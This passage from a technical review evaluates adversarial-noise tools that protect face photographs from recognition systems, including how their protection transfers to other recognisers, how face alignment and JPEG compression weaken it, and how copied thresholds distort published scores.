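That breach is small, but other omissions could matter far more. Oh and colleagues assume a fixed recogniser because they think neither side would often have the resources to train a modern network. They regard a game that includes retraining as an open problem. Their assumption about resources is hard to accept for a commercial operator, since a short round of extra training defeated both Fawkes and LowKey in 2021 experiments. They would handle unknown countermeasures by adding them to the list as they appear, but that comes too late for pictures people have already posted.

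The game also allows the operator only one try, but an operator who keeps the photograph can try every countermeasure. Randomising then stops helping, because the operator no longer has to guess which noise the user chose. In the invented game, an operator who tried both countermeasures would identify between 60% and 70% of pictures with noise A and between 50% and 70% of those with noise B, depending on how often the two countermeasures succeed on the same pictures. Against the user's mixed strategy, the operator would identify between 54% and 70% of pictures, instead of 35%.

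The same calculation on Oh and colleagues' figures gives a better result for the user. If the operator tried all six options once on pictures protected by the 61/39 strategy, the right name would come up for between 9% and 21% of them. That exceeds the 7.3% bound but is far below 87.8%. The operator might also get several different names for one picture and have to work out which was right. Repeating the random shifts, noise and crops could raise the rate.

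Even a low identification rate for each photograph can add up. If the operator has a 7.3% chance of identifying each of 20 photographs, and the chances are independent, it has a 78% chance of identifying at least one. If the person posted the photographs separately, most would remain unidentified, but if all 20 are on one pseudonymous dating profile, a single match exposes the whole profile.

### Whether partial protection gives false confidence

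The most serious objection to limited protection is that people may act as though it were complete and, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear, post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that perturbations give "a false sense of privacy", which they attribute partly to the usual optimisation method of limiting visible change and then maximising the distance between embeddings. A tool that works this way always returns a presentable picture, even if the distance is too small to prevent a match. They propose instead to require a set level of privacy and then minimise the visible change. A tool built that way could at least warn the user when it fell short. But it could measure privacy only on its surrogate models, so the operator's recogniser might still match a picture that had passed the check.

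To see how the harm could arise, suppose 100 people use a tool. Of these, 80 would have posted their pictures anyway and 20 post only because they trust the tool. At first it hides 60 of the 100 from face search, so an operator can identify 40 people, compared with 80 without it. Later the operator gets a recogniser that resists the noise and can identify all 100, 20 more than without the tool. Whether the tool did more good than harm depends on how many people it persuaded to post and how long it worked.

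Radiya-Dixit and colleagues do not estimate how many people post photos because of a tool. But the worry is plausible, since Shawn Shan advised people to post more pictures, all of them cloaked. Anyone who followed that advice gave operators more material to use once the cloaks failed.

The usual answer is to state the limits openly and treat the noise as an addition to caution. *Who Wore It Best And Who Paid Less* takes this position, warning that Fawkes's protection may weaken as recognisers improve and that people still need to be careful about what they share. The answer works best for pictures that would be online anyway, such as a staff photograph required by an employer, because if the noise fails, the user is mostly no worse off than without it.

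The case for limited protection is less convincing for people who are deciding whether to post at all, because they have to know how far to trust the tool. In their conclusion, Shan and colleagues claim 100% protection against three companies' systems but also admit that Fawkes is not future-proof. The 100% figure is easier to remember, but it was out of date within about six months of Fawkes's release, by which time Microsoft's system could recognise people despite their cloaks. A new warning could not help anyone whose pictures an operator had already copied.

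## Whether the noise fools recognisers it was not made against

A user who perturbs a photograph almost never has access to the recogniser that will process it, because face search companies keep their recognisers private. Testing the noise on a company's own service would often mean uploading the original photograph first, and *Face-Off* (2020), an early face-obfuscation system, gives this as a reason not to test there. Zhang and colleagues treat this lack of access as the defining situation for the whole field. To protect the user, the noise has to transfer from a surrogate to a recogniser that may have a different architecture, different training photographs and a different loss function.

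### The usual test

Researchers usually measure transfer with four public recognisers: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. They compute the noise on three and test the altered photographs on the fourth, holding out each recogniser in turn and averaging the four results. In the dodging version that Parlayıcı and colleagues describe, a photograph counts as protected if its cosine similarity to the original falls below the threshold.

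Hiding a perturbed photograph from its own original is harder than hiding it from other photographs of the same person, though the comparison may seem unrealistic because the user posts only the perturbed version. On portraits of 142 celebrities, at a false accept rate of 1%, MI-FGSM noise hid 74.7% of the photographs from their own originals and 92.1% from up to nine other photographs of the same person.

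The choice of recognisers is a bigger weakness. All four date from 2016 to 2019. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace belong to the InsightFace family and take input images of the same size, so whenever one is held out, the surrogates include two related models.

The result also depends heavily on the noise budget. On 300 photographs, MI-FGSM's average success rate rose from 3.2% at 8/255 to 25.2% at 12/255, 59.6% at 16/255 and 93.2% at 26/255. One method can therefore appear to transfer better than another simply because its developers allowed more noise.

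### TIP-IM and its ten targets

Yang and colleagues call their method TIP-IM. As described earlier, it moves a photograph towards another person and away from the user, with a penalty for looking unnatural. It also has a list of ten possible target people and chooses among them again at every step. The software takes a trial step towards each target and, for each resulting photograph x′, computes

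D(f(x′), f(x)) − minₜ D(f(x′), f(t))

This is the distance to the user's original minus the distance to the nearest target. The software keeps the trial step with the largest value, so the search can switch to another target if progress towards the first one stalls. Each step takes ten gradient computations instead of one.

In the main test, the operator searched with one photograph of each of 500 users, perturbed with a budget of 12/255. The gallery held clean photographs of those users, the ten targets and 500 other people. The table gives the percentage of searches with each result when the surrogate was ArcFace.

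| Recogniser | A target ranked first | User not ranked first | A target in the top five | User not in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the surrogate) | 97.2 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| MobileFace | 69.8 | 79.4 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| ResNet50 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| FaceNet | 32.8 | 73.4 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| SphereFace | 13.2 | 85.2 | 32.0 | 76.6 |
| CosFace | 11.4 | 84.0 | 31.0 | 73.8 |

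The paper claims a protection rate of over 95%, but the noise reached that rate only against the surrogate, the recogniser it was made against. Against the five unseen recognisers, it kept the user out of first place in 70% to 85% of searches and out of the top five in 57% to 77%.

Choosing among targets helped impersonation much more than dodging. DIM, an earlier transfer method, aims at a single target and randomly transforms the picture at each step. On MobileFace, DIM put a target first in 16.8% of searches, compared with 69.8% for TIP-IM. The user did not come first in 67.6% of searches with DIM and 79.4% with TIP-IM.

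Without the penalty for unnatural images, noise made on ArcFace gave an average SSIM of 0.65. With the strongest penalty tested, SSIM rose to 0.78, but fewer photographs succeeded at impersonation.

### Impersonation that does not hide the user

Even when a target ranks first, the user can still appear lower in the results. On ResNet50, a target appeared in the top five in 80.6% of searches, but the user was absent from the top five in only 56.8%, so both appeared there in at least 23.8% of searches.

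The same problem arises when an operator uses a threshold. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues showed that a photograph that impersonates someone else on an unseen recogniser may still match the user. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite this finding and conclude that impersonation rates overstate privacy. They also note that the headline results in this field's papers are usually for impersonation.

Judging noise by impersonation can lead a user to choose the wrong surrogate. Yang and colleagues recommend ArcFace because noise made on it transfers well. On the four recognisers that were new to both surrogates, ArcFace noise got an impersonation target ranked first more often than ResNet50 noise did (31.8% against 27.0% on average), but it kept the user out of first place less often (80.5% against 84.0%). These figures favour ResNet50 for a user who wants privacy.

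TIP-IM's test on a commercial service has the same gap. Yang and colleagues searched Tencent's face search service with 20 photographs, and it ranked the right person first every time. After they perturbed the photographs, a target came first in six searches and in the top five in 16. The users' own pictures also received lower similarity scores. But the paper does not report how many searches still ranked the user first, so the only confirmed cases of dodging at rank-1 are the six in which a target came first.

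### SSM-Attack and where to spend the budget

Most methods apply the same cap to every pixel, although noise on a background wall does little to change a face's embedding. Parlayıcı and colleagues published SSM-Attack in October 2026 to distribute the noise better. A neural network first predicts a separate budget for each pixel, up to 26/255, and an iterative search then computes noise within those limits. In the usual four-recogniser test, SSM-Attack protected 92.9% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 54.8% for MI-FGSM at a uniform 16/255. (The same researchers found a month later that some of this protection disappears when the operator aligns faces properly.)

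Much of that difference comes from the higher cap. At a uniform 26/255, MI-FGSM scored 93.2% on a smaller sample, about the same as SSM-Attack. But SSM-Attack changes the picture less. Its average SSIM was 0.890, while MI-FGSM's was 0.641 even at the lower cap of 16/255.

It isn't clear how much the network adds beyond putting more noise on the face. In a separate experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced a uniform budget with a smooth bump centred on the face, keeping the average at 16/255. Success rose from 60.1% to 92.9%, matching SSM-Attack's score, although the bump allowed changes of up to 32 levels at its peak.

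### One mask for all of a person's photographs

TIP-IM and SSM-Attack compute new noise for every picture. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, argue that this is too much work for ordinary users, especially for video, where every frame needs its own noise. OPOM, short for "one person one mask", computes a single perturbation from a few photographs of a person, who can then add it to all the others. It solves

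maximise Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ + δ), H), subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where the xᵢ are the training photographs, H is a model of the region that the person's embeddings occupy, and D is the distance to the nearest point of H.

Zhong and Deng tried three models of that region. The class centre is the average of the training embeddings. The affine hull contains every weighted sum of them whose weights add to one, and the convex hull contains only the sums with no negative weights. For two photographs, the class centre is the midpoint between their embeddings, the affine hull is the infinite line through them, and the convex hull is the segment between them. The two hulls represent photographs the user has not supplied, such as one with an expression between those in the other two.

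*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* tested masks made with and without these models against six recognisers, measuring the share of searches in which the user did not come first. With an ArcFace surrogate, masks that treated each photograph's embedding as a separate point averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.8% for the affine hull, 73.1% for the class centre and 74.2% for the convex hull. The affine hull may do worse than the other two because it extends without limit, so moving an embedding along it, even far beyond any real photograph of the person, does not increase the embedding's distance from the hull.

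FaceCloak, the tool from that paper, averaged 85.4% in the same comparison and kept the user out of the top five in 79.3% of searches. It computes its mask from as few as eight synthetic photographs of the user, moving them all towards a dissimilar face and away from a similar one. It allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in textured areas where people are less likely to notice noise.

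### Choosing surrogates that fail differently

*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Chameleon, which also computes a reusable mask, the P3-Mask. The software processes the user's photographs in batches of four and adjusts the mask to increase the average angle between masked and clean embeddings. It adds a penalty if SSIM falls too far, and includes cropping and resizing in the calculation.

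Chameleon also chooses its surrogates systematically. It finds the photographs that each available recogniser gets wrong, then looks for a set of recognisers that make different mistakes. Noise that fools such a set is less likely to depend on a quirk they share.

To test this, Chow and colleagues masked the gallery pictures of ten celebrities and searched a gallery of nearly 50,000 pictures with 123 clean probes. The protection rate was the share of probes for which the nearest gallery picture showed somebody else. Masks made with the most diverse pair of surrogates, which differed in both architecture and training set, achieved average protection rates of 90.65% to 97.42% on six unseen recognisers.

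The least diverse pair was two similar networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained on the same photographs. Their masks had a perfect score against an unseen ResNet-50 trained on those photographs too, but scored only 11.38% against EfficientNet, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data. Adding that ResNet-50 as a third surrogate lowered the rate against EfficientNet to 2.44%, but raised it against three other unseen recognisers, in one case from 60.16% to 78.86%. An extra surrogate that resembles the existing ones can therefore help against some recognisers without fixing the mask's worst weakness. A user who tested a mask on a recogniser similar to the surrogates could conclude that it worked perfectly when it would fail against others.

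### *Protego* and changes of pose

OPOM and Chameleon apply a flat mask that fits a face looking at the camera. On a turned head, the noise meant for the nose may land on a cheek. Wang and colleagues' *Protego* instead stores the noise in a UV map, a flattened layout of the face in which each position always represents the same feature, such as the tip of the nose. For a new photograph, a network estimates which position in the layout each pixel corresponds to, and the software copies the noise from there, so noise computed for the left ear stays on it when the head turns.

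*Protego* also tries to stop a person's protected photographs from matching one another, which the earlier reusable masks allow. It puts the cosine similarities between the protected photographs in a batch into a matrix G and maximises log det G. For two photographs with cosine similarity c, the determinant is

det G = 1 − c²

If the recogniser gives the photographs nearly identical embeddings, with c = 0.95, the determinant is about 0.10. It rises to 0.75 at c = 0.5 and to its maximum of 1 when the embeddings are perpendicular. The determinant's logarithm falls without limit as the embeddings become more similar, so the method strongly favours separating near-duplicates. A second term pushes each protected photograph away from its clean version.

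The main results given earlier come from FaceScrub. Results on a second dataset, LFW, were similar. Recall on LFW was 70.09% without protection. It fell to at most 2.22% when only the search photographs or only the gallery photographs carried the noise, and to 20.00% when both did.

### What a reusable mask costs and reveals

Chow and colleagues measured 105.12 seconds per face for TIP-IM and Fawkes, using a graphics processor, and 0.0076 seconds to apply a Chameleon mask. For an album of 200 faces, TIP-IM or Fawkes would take nearly six hours, while Chameleon would take about a second and a half once the mask exists. A phone can apply the mask. Zhong and Deng also point to a privacy benefit, because someone who relies on a server for the computation has to send it photographs only once, instead of uploading every new picture.

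A reusable mask isn't necessarily weaker in practice. With the same budget, Chameleon matched or beat TIP-IM and Fawkes on unseen recognisers. It also changed pictures less than TIP-IM (SSIM of 0.949 against 0.885), but slightly more than Fawkes (0.961). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing the mask, because Chameleon also used more carefully chosen surrogates.

On the surrogate, the best noise for a single image is at least as effective as a reusable mask with the same budget, since that mask is one of the perturbations available to the search. This is not guaranteed on an unseen recogniser. A mask that has to work on many photographs cannot exploit the peculiarities of one, which might help it transfer.

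But reusing the noise makes it easier for observers to estimate. If someone aligns and averages the faces in 100 photographs with the same mask, differences in lighting, expression and background largely average out, but the mask remains. If a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 40 levels across pictures, averaging 100 independent pictures reduces that to four levels, well below the mask's maximum of 16. The average still contains the user's face, so the observer would have to separate the face from the mask, perhaps by comparing it with an average of clean photographs. Noise computed separately for each picture would mostly cancel in such an average.

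Anyone who obtains a Chameleon mask can undo the protection by adding the mask back. For one celebrity, this raised average recognition accuracy from 6.82% to 100%, while with an incorrect mask accuracy was 1.14%. Chow and colleagues present this as a feature because users could give the mask to a trusted site that tags faces. They argue that an outsider cannot reproduce the mask without the same clean photographs and the same random numbers. But an outsider who cannot get an identical mask by rerunning the software might still be able to estimate it from pictures the user has posted.

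### Makeup and generated changes

Another group of methods makes visible changes that people may accept as natural, rather than keeping the noise small. AMT-GAN transfers makeup from another picture and hides the perturbation in it. CLIP2Protect searches an image generator's internal codes for makeup that matches a written description. *DiffAM* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise in many steps, and reports a gain of 12.98% over earlier methods on unseen recognisers. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, found that the steps that remove noise tend to remove the protective changes too. They add learned inputs that guide the model to keep more of those changes, and a component that preserves the structure of the user's face. Makeup methods often achieve high protection rates, but they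 may not suit people who don't normally wear makeup. Their scores can also be hard to reproduce. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released DiffAM code and got 31.6% success at impersonation, compared with 75.79% in its paper, and could explain only part of the difference.

### How unfamiliar the test recognisers are

A recogniser can be absent from the surrogates and still closely resemble them. In *Protego*'s default test, the operator's recogniser combined the AdaFace training method, a 50-layer architecture and the CASIA-WebFace dataset. Two of the nine surrogates had the same method and architecture, and three had the same architecture and dataset, so only the combination was new. The recogniser was also much weaker than the strongest surrogate, with a recall of 71.68% on unprotected pictures against 97.36%. Chow and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. All of Chameleon's surrogates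 used the ArcFace training method, yet masks made with the most diverse team of three also worked against FaceNet and MagFace, which use other methods.

The same problem affects the usual four-recogniser test. Parlayıcı and colleagues took photographs they had protected for that test and scored them on three newer recognisers trained on larger datasets. They kept that test's whole-picture input, so only the recognisers changed. SSM-Attack's average success fell from 92.9% to 75.5%, and MI-FGSM's from 54.8% to 40.9%.

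Even these newer recognisers were trained specifically on faces, as were the public recognisers in the TIP-IM, Chameleon and *Protego* tests. An operator could instead adapt a general vision-language model, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with CLIP when they tested LowKey. Good results on face-trained networks are therefore weak evidence that a mask would work against a recogniser adapted from a general model.

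## Whether the noise survives a real recognition pipeline

The usual four-recogniser test skips the front end, which would align and crop the face. The recogniser instead receives the whole photograph, shrunk to fit its input, so the test doesn't show whether the noise still works after alignment and cropping. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same protected pictures with and without a realistic front end. They found that the usual test had greatly overstated the protection from some methods and understated it for another.

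### What the tests gave the recogniser

Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed thirteen methods published from 2021 to 2026, reading the released code where they could. For seven methods, the code shrank the whole photograph. For four, it cropped the photograph to the box a detector drew around the face, but did not align the eyes, nose and mouth with a template. One paper did not document how the photograph was prepared. Only TIP-IM's evaluation, from 2021, aligned the face as deployed systems do.

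These differences make published scores hard to compare. Two papers tested the makeup method AMT-GAN on the same dataset with the same nominal thresholds, but one reported 77.0% success against IRSE50 and the other 53.3%. Salar and colleagues' released code crops the face to test impersonation but uses the whole photograph to test dodging.

### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the usual recognisers. The earliest use Parlayıcı and colleagues found is in code from July 2021, and seven later programs repeat the values to six decimal places. None of the papers explains where the numbers came from. The thresholds are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%, which the researchers checked on 500 clean portraits.

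| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole pictures | False accepts with copied threshold, aligned | False accepts with copied threshold, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

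The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces but too low for whole pictures. Whole pictures of different people often share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more similar, so the threshold has to be higher to avoid false matches.

A threshold that is too low understates dodging success and overstates impersonation success. Suppose MobileFace gives a protected whole picture a score of 0.35 against the user's own photograph. With the copied threshold of 0.302, this is a match and dodging fails, but with the correct threshold of 0.402, dodging succeeds. If the 0.35 is instead a score against the impersonation target, impersonation succeeds with the copied threshold but fails with the correct one. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds in their tests of two makeup methods, impersonation success on whole pictures fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN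 and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

For dodging, the two faults partly offset each other, because using whole pictures tends to exaggerate protection while the low threshold understates it. When the faces were aligned, MI-FGSM seemed to lose 19.3 percentage points with the copied thresholds, but it lost 30.5 with the correct ones.

### The same pictures after alignment

For the main comparison, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 1,000 portraits they had protected for the usual test. They left the files unchanged and varied only the front end, setting a separate threshold for each front end.

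Alignment cut MI-FGSM's average success rate from 54.8% to 24.4%. SSM-Attack, the researchers' own method, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

The drop for MI-FGSM is probably larger than it should be. When the researchers made this noise, they gave one surrogate, FaceNet, images with wrongly scaled colour values, which made the noise depend more on the other surrogates. With noise remade using the correct scaling, protection fell from 60.2% to 38.3% on a sample of 300 portraits. This loss is still large, but it is 36% of the original protection instead of 56%.

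Alignment also weakened protection against other photographs of the same person. In the test on 142 celebrities described earlier, it cut MI-FGSM's success from 92.1% to 64.6% and SSM-Attack's from 100% to 96.0%. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test a search through a large gallery of different people.

TIP-IM succeeded on 17.8% of whole pictures and 42.9% of aligned faces. Before the test, the researchers predicted that it would do worse on whole pictures because its software computes the noise on an aligned face and then maps it back into the photograph. It came last of four methods on whole pictures, by 42.4 points, but scored within the range of the other three on aligned faces. A researcher choosing a method from the whole-picture results would have wrongly dismissed it.

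Impersonation gave a different result. With correct thresholds, alignment lowered AMT-GAN's success only from 14.1% to 12.8% (a difference that could be due to chance) and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points. The copied thresholds therefore explain the inflated impersonation scores, while the unaligned input mainly distorts the dodging scores. However, the impersonation tests used two makeup methods and the dodging tests used pixel noise, so the type of image change may matter as well as the task.

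### Why alignment weakens the noise

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the parts of the front end one at a time to measure how each affected the noise's protection. Resampling the face at its new size and position reduced protection the most, by 26.6 points for MI-FGSM and 9.5 for SSM-Attack. Cropping, which discards any noise outside the face, reduced it by 4.7 and 0.4 points respectively, and rotation reduced it by 1.5 points for MI-FGSM. The noise also shifted the detector's landmark estimates by about 2.6 pixels, and the resulting slight misalignment increased protection by 1.8 points for MI-FGSM and 3.8 for SSM-Attack.

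Resampling means calculating a new grid of pixels from an old one. The test portraits were 256 pixels wide, and most of the recognisers take an input 112 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole picture to that size means taking a sample every 2.29 pixels. The aligned crop is only about 199 pixels wide, so the samples are 1.78 pixels apart, and the face reaches the recogniser 1.28 times larger than it would if the whole picture were shrunk.

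In this simplified example, a resize keeps every second pixel in a row of twelve. The fine noise alternates between +8 and −8, and the coarse noise is +8 for the first six pixels and −8 for the last six.

| Noise | Keeping pixels 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | Keeping pixels 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | +8, +8, +8, +8, +8, +8 | −8, −8, −8, −8, −8, −8 |
| Coarse | +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8 | +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8 |

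If the surrogate always receives the odd-numbered pixels, the search optimises the noise for a steady +8. An operator whose grid starts one pixel later gets a steady −8 instead. The coarse noise is unaffected by this shift, but it is sensitive to scale. If the face arrives a third larger, with a sample every 1.5 pixels, the coarse noise becomes four values of +8 followed by four of −8. It keeps its full strength, but the search optimised it for bands three pixels wide.

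When Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling positions by half an output pixel and changed nothing else, MI-FGSM's success rate on IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack's noise is mostly coarse, and the same shift lowered its success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of the four recognisers. Enlarging the faces had a much greater effect on SSM-Attack. Its success rate on IR152 fell from 95.3% for aligned faces at their original scale to 71.0% at 1.28 times that scale and 52.3% at 1.47 times.

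Results on a dataset with different framing confirmed this. In LADN, a set of makeup portraits, the face is only 1.10 times as large after alignment as in the whole picture, compared with 1.31 times for the celebrity portraits. On one newer recogniser, SSM-Attack lost 8.2 points after alignment on LADN and 52.8 on the celebrity portraits. MI-FGSM, which depends more on the grid than on the scale, lost 70.8 points on LADN and 52.3 on the celebrity portraits.

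Shared grids also inflate the usual measure of transfer between recognisers, because noise made on two of the three recognisers with 112-pixel inputs can exploit the grid they share with the third. FaceNet, the fourth, takes 160-pixel inputs. When the researchers resized FaceNet's pictures to the 112-pixel grid first, MI-FGSM's loss from alignment rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

Coarse noise does not by itself give good protection. With an average budget of 16/255 spread evenly over the picture, fine noise succeeded on 38.4% of aligned faces and coarse noise on 31.5%. The face-centred budget described earlier, which has a higher peak, raised these rates to 86.0% and 87.6%.

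### Measuring the loss without a threshold

A success rate that is already close to 0% cannot fall much, and one near 100% can hide a large fall in the pictures' safety margins. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compared the similarity scores directly. Let cos_whole be the similarity between a protected picture and its clean original when the recogniser receives both whole, and cos_aligned the similarity when it receives both aligned. The paired cosine shift is

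Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

A negative value means that alignment made the protected picture more similar to its original, so the whole-picture test overstated the protection.

The formula comes from the picture's margin below the threshold, τ − cos. Going from the whole picture to the aligned face changes this margin by

(τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole)

For a picture without noise, both cosines are 1, so the change in margin is just the difference between the thresholds and has nothing to do with the protection. Subtracting that difference leaves Δcos, which doesn't depend on either threshold. In an invented example, a protected picture scores 0.20 whole, with a threshold of 0.30, and 0.35 aligned, with a threshold of 0.27. Its margin falls from 0.10 to −0.08, a change of −0.18. The thresholds account for −0.03 of this, and the remaining −0.15 is Δcos (0.20 − 0.35).

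In a test with budgets from 8/255 to 32/255, alignment reduced MI-FGSM's protection by 2.7 points at the smallest budget, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at the largest. The loss was small at 8/255 because few pictures were protected even without alignment, and at 32/255 because most pictures were well below the threshold. The paired cosine shift stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 at every budget.

The shift doesn't show whether an operator will find a match, which still depends on a threshold. It is also less stable than the budget test suggests. MI-FGSM noise made with the wrong colour scaling for FaceNet produced a shift of −0.109, while noise made with the correct scaling and the same budget produced −0.046. Averages over recognisers can also be misleading. SSM-Attack's average shift was only −0.013 because it averaged −0.063 on three recognisers but +0.136 on MobileFace, and the researchers could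 only partly explain why MobileFace behaved differently.

### Newer recognisers and commercial services

Alignment weakened the noise more on the three newer recognisers. MI-FGSM's average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%, and SSM-Attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%. The flaw in the MI-FGSM noise made little difference here, since the remade version also lost at least 71% of its protection on each recogniser.

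To check that their own alignment code had not caused the results, Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated part of the test with the front end supplied with the recognisers and got similar results. They also tried cropping the detector's box without aligning the face, and expected a success rate between those for whole pictures and aligned faces. But on one recogniser, noise made for whole pictures succeeded on 74.7% of whole pictures, 20.0% of aligned faces and 10.0% of box crops. Scores from box crops, such as those reported for *Protego*, therefore cannot replace scores from aligned faces.

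The commercial services Face++ and Amazon Rekognition gave similar results. For 99 pictures with MI-FGSM noise, the whole-picture test predicted 72.0% protection on Face++ and the aligned test predicted 13.0%. The measured protection was 13.1%. For SSM-Attack, the whole-picture test predicted 100%, the aligned test predicted 72.0%, and the measured protection was 61.6%.

On Rekognition, at the similarity threshold of 80 that Amazon documents for a match, MI-FGSM protected 8% of pictures and SSM-Attack protected 18%. An operator could set the threshold much lower, because none of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10. At a threshold of 10, MI-FGSM protected no pictures and SSM-Attack protected 7%.

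### Including alignment in the calculation

The remedy is to give the surrogate the same input that the operator's recogniser will receive. The software replaces f(resize(x + δ)) in the objective with f(A(x + δ)), where A aligns and crops the face. The rotation, scaling and cropping in A are differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through them to the pixels of the original photograph. LowKey introduced this step in 2021, and later methods dropped it. Parlayıcı and colleagues credit LowKey with the idea.

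Their version also allows for uncertainty about how the operator detects and aligns faces. The face detector is not differentiable, so at each step the software shifts the landmarks at random, typically by one or two pixels, to imitate another detector's errors. On average, it uses the aligned face in half of the steps and the whole picture in the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures protected when the operator aligns faces.

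| Test | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with alignment | SSM-Attack | SSM-Attack with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual four recognisers | 24.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 98.2 |
| Three newer recognisers | 1.9 | 47.3 | 35.1 | 83.9 |
| Face++ | 13.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 88.9 |
| Rekognition, threshold 80 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 74.0 |

The average SSIM hardly changed for either method, so the gains did not come from stronger noise. Randomly varying the scale accounted for about half of SSM-Attack's gain on the usual recognisers, raising its success rate from 86.0% to 92.2% without any knowledge of the alignment.

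Some of the loss remained on the newer recognisers, where both methods did about nine points worse on aligned faces than on whole pictures. This was partly because the surrogates were old. Adding one modern recogniser to the surrogates for MI-FGSM raised the attack's success rate on aligned faces from 77.3% to 87.7% against one unseen recogniser and from 60.3% to 86.0% against another.

Using the aligned face at every step, with only the old surrogates, gave 89.7% and 75.3% on the same two recognisers, better than the 77.3% and 60.3% from mixing in whole pictures. It gives less protection if an operator does use whole pictures, but it seems the better choice for a user concerned about deployed systems.

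### When the operator uses a different face detector

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the operator's face detector differs from the one the user's software assumed. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and gave the user and the operator the same recogniser, so only the front end differed. When both sides used the same detector, LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM protected nearly every picture. In the worst mismatches, LowKey's success rate fell to 22%.

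A mismatch matters more when the two detectors crop the face more differently. MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace draw similar boxes, and LowKey noise made with MTCNN succeeded on 98% of pictures when the operator used YOLO and 99% when the operator used RetinaFace. With OpenCV's detector, it succeeded on 66%. Croft and colleagues raised that to 90% by averaging the objective over crops from five detectors and four random resizes. The resizing formula mattered little. In all sixteen combinations of the user's and operator's formulas, LowKey kept the average similarity to the original between −0.45 and −0.59.

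The noise can also move the detector's box. For their main results, Croft and colleagues used the box from the original picture, but an operator has only the protected picture. When they ran MTCNN again on protected pictures made with MTCNN, the new box overlapped the old one by about 94%, and this shift raised the similarity for LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, a shift in the landmarks slightly helped the user instead. They attribute the difference to Croft and colleagues having optimised the noise for one exact crop.

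The choice of detector matters much less if the operator aligns faces, a step that Croft and colleagues left out. Alignment moves the landmarks to the same template positions whichever detector found them. On aligned faces, SSM-Attack succeeded on 86.0% of pictures with MTCNN and 84.5% with RetinaFace.

### JPEG compression

Websites commonly compress photographs as JPEGs. The format splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors are generally larger for finer patterns, because people are less likely to notice errors in those patterns.

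In JPEG's standard brightness table for quality 50, one of the coarsest patterns has a divisor of 11 and the finest has 99. Suppose noise adds 20 to each in a block where both were zero. Dividing the coarse pattern's 20 by 11 gives about 1.8, which rounds to 2 and comes back as 22 when the software opens the file. Dividing the fine pattern's 20 by 99 gives about 0.2, which rounds to 0, so that part of the noise is lost.

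In Parlayıcı and colleagues' whole-picture test, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 55.9% at JPEG quality 100 to 35.5% at quality 50 and 28.7% at quality 30, while SSM-Attack's fell only from 93.2% to 92.0% over the same range. LowKey's blurred term also favours coarse noise, and Cherepanova and colleagues found that saving its pictures as JPEGs raised Azure's recognition rate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

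A simple way to get coarser noise is to shrink the picture before every gradient step and enlarge it afterwards. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this on impersonation in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, with IRSE50 as the surrogate. The table gives the success rates on IR152.

| JPEG quality | Ordinary repeated steps | With smoothing |
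|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 40.3% | 56.3% |
| 75 | 35.3% | 54.4% |
| 50 | 31.1% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 22.9% | 33.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from better transfer, since the smoothed noise was already ahead before any compression. It also resisted mild compression better, losing 3% of its success at quality 75 while the ordinary noise lost 12%. At quality 25, the losses were almost the same (40% and 43%). The published procedure resizes the photograph along with the noise, so it should also soften the picture a little. Guo and colleagues did not test dodging.

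Removing the fine part of the noise after computing it makes the noise less effective, because recognisers use fine detail too. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) measured about 68% success on uncompressed pictures for noise filtered this way, against 72% without the filter. They divided 112-pixel faces into 112 frequency bands and found that recognisers relied most on the lowest 20 or so and also used the next 20, while JPEG mainly weakened those above 50. Noise in the middle bands is therefore useful for fooling a recogniser and mostly survives compression.

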